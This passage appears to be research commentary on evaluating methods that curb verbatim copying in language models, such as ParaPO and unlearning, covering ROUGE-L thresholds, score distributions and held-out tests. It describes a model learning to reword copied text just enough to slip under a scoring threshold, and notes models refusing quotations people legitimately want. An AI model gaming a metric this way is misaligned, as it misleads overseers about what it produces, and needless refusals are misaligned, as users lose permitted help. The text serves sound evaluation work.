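The reply is largely right, but it holds better for news reports than for novels, because a thorough paraphrase of a novel can still copy its characters and plot. Light rewording doesn't help the developer in either case, since a court can treat a superficially altered text as a copy. How much the developer has gained therefore depends on how much the new outputs differ from the old ones, which can't be determined from the score used in training.

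Measures not used in training are more informative. ParaPO uses ROUGE-L both to select training passages and to score its book test, where the cut-off is 0.5. For a 50-token excerpt, an output that keeps 25 of the original tokens in order scores exactly 0.5 and passes, although unrelated books score far lower. Reporting the longest shared run and the edit distance as well would show whether passing outputs are new text or broken-up copies.

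The spread of scores can also reveal whether a model has learned to reword copied text just enough to score below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and, before training, 150 of 1,000 test outputs score above it and 20 score between 0.4 and 0.5. After training, only ten score above 0.5. If 160 now score between 0.4 and 0.5, the model has moved its copies just below the threshold, but if only 25 do, copying has declined. Pham and colleagues checked their own method this way and found 9.2 percent of the model's sentences just below the copying threshold, compared with 11.3 percent before training.

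These extra measures stay useful only while they don't influence how the model is trained or which version is released. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best edit distance is also optimizing edit distance, though more slowly than by training on it directly.

Testing for paraphrase requires a person or a capable AI judge to check, sentence by sentence, whether the output makes the same points as the source in the same order. It also requires a matched comparison, such as giving the same prompts to a model that was never trained on the source. Scharrenberg and Sun's results would be much easier to interpret if the original and unlearned models had been given identical prompts.

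Wei and colleagues test for memorized wording by checking whether a model prefers a sentence to its paraphrase. ParaPO trains the model to prefer the paraphrase, so a low result after ParaPO would no longer show that the wording is gone.

Testing on sources not used in training shows whether a change generalizes. Unlearning looked perfect on the books it targeted but did little for web pages, which a test on the books alone would have missed. Pham and colleagues used three sets of questions from outside their training data, two checking models not used in training, and human readers. On 250 questions, the readers found 24.8 percent of the sentences from their method unsupported, compared with 33.2 percent from the original model. An equivalent evaluation for memorized text would include works from other genres, longer prompts like Kassem's, and an attempt to recover the text by fine-tuning.

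None of these checks would detect that the model had stopped providing quotations people want. A developer would have to test for that separately by asking for famous speeches and poems, and count the refusals as well.

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by using the score only in a filter outside the model. Training then does not push the model to adapt to the filter, although some near-copies will still get through. This separation ends if the developer later trains the model to avoid the blocked answers, because the filter's threshold then becomes part of the reward.
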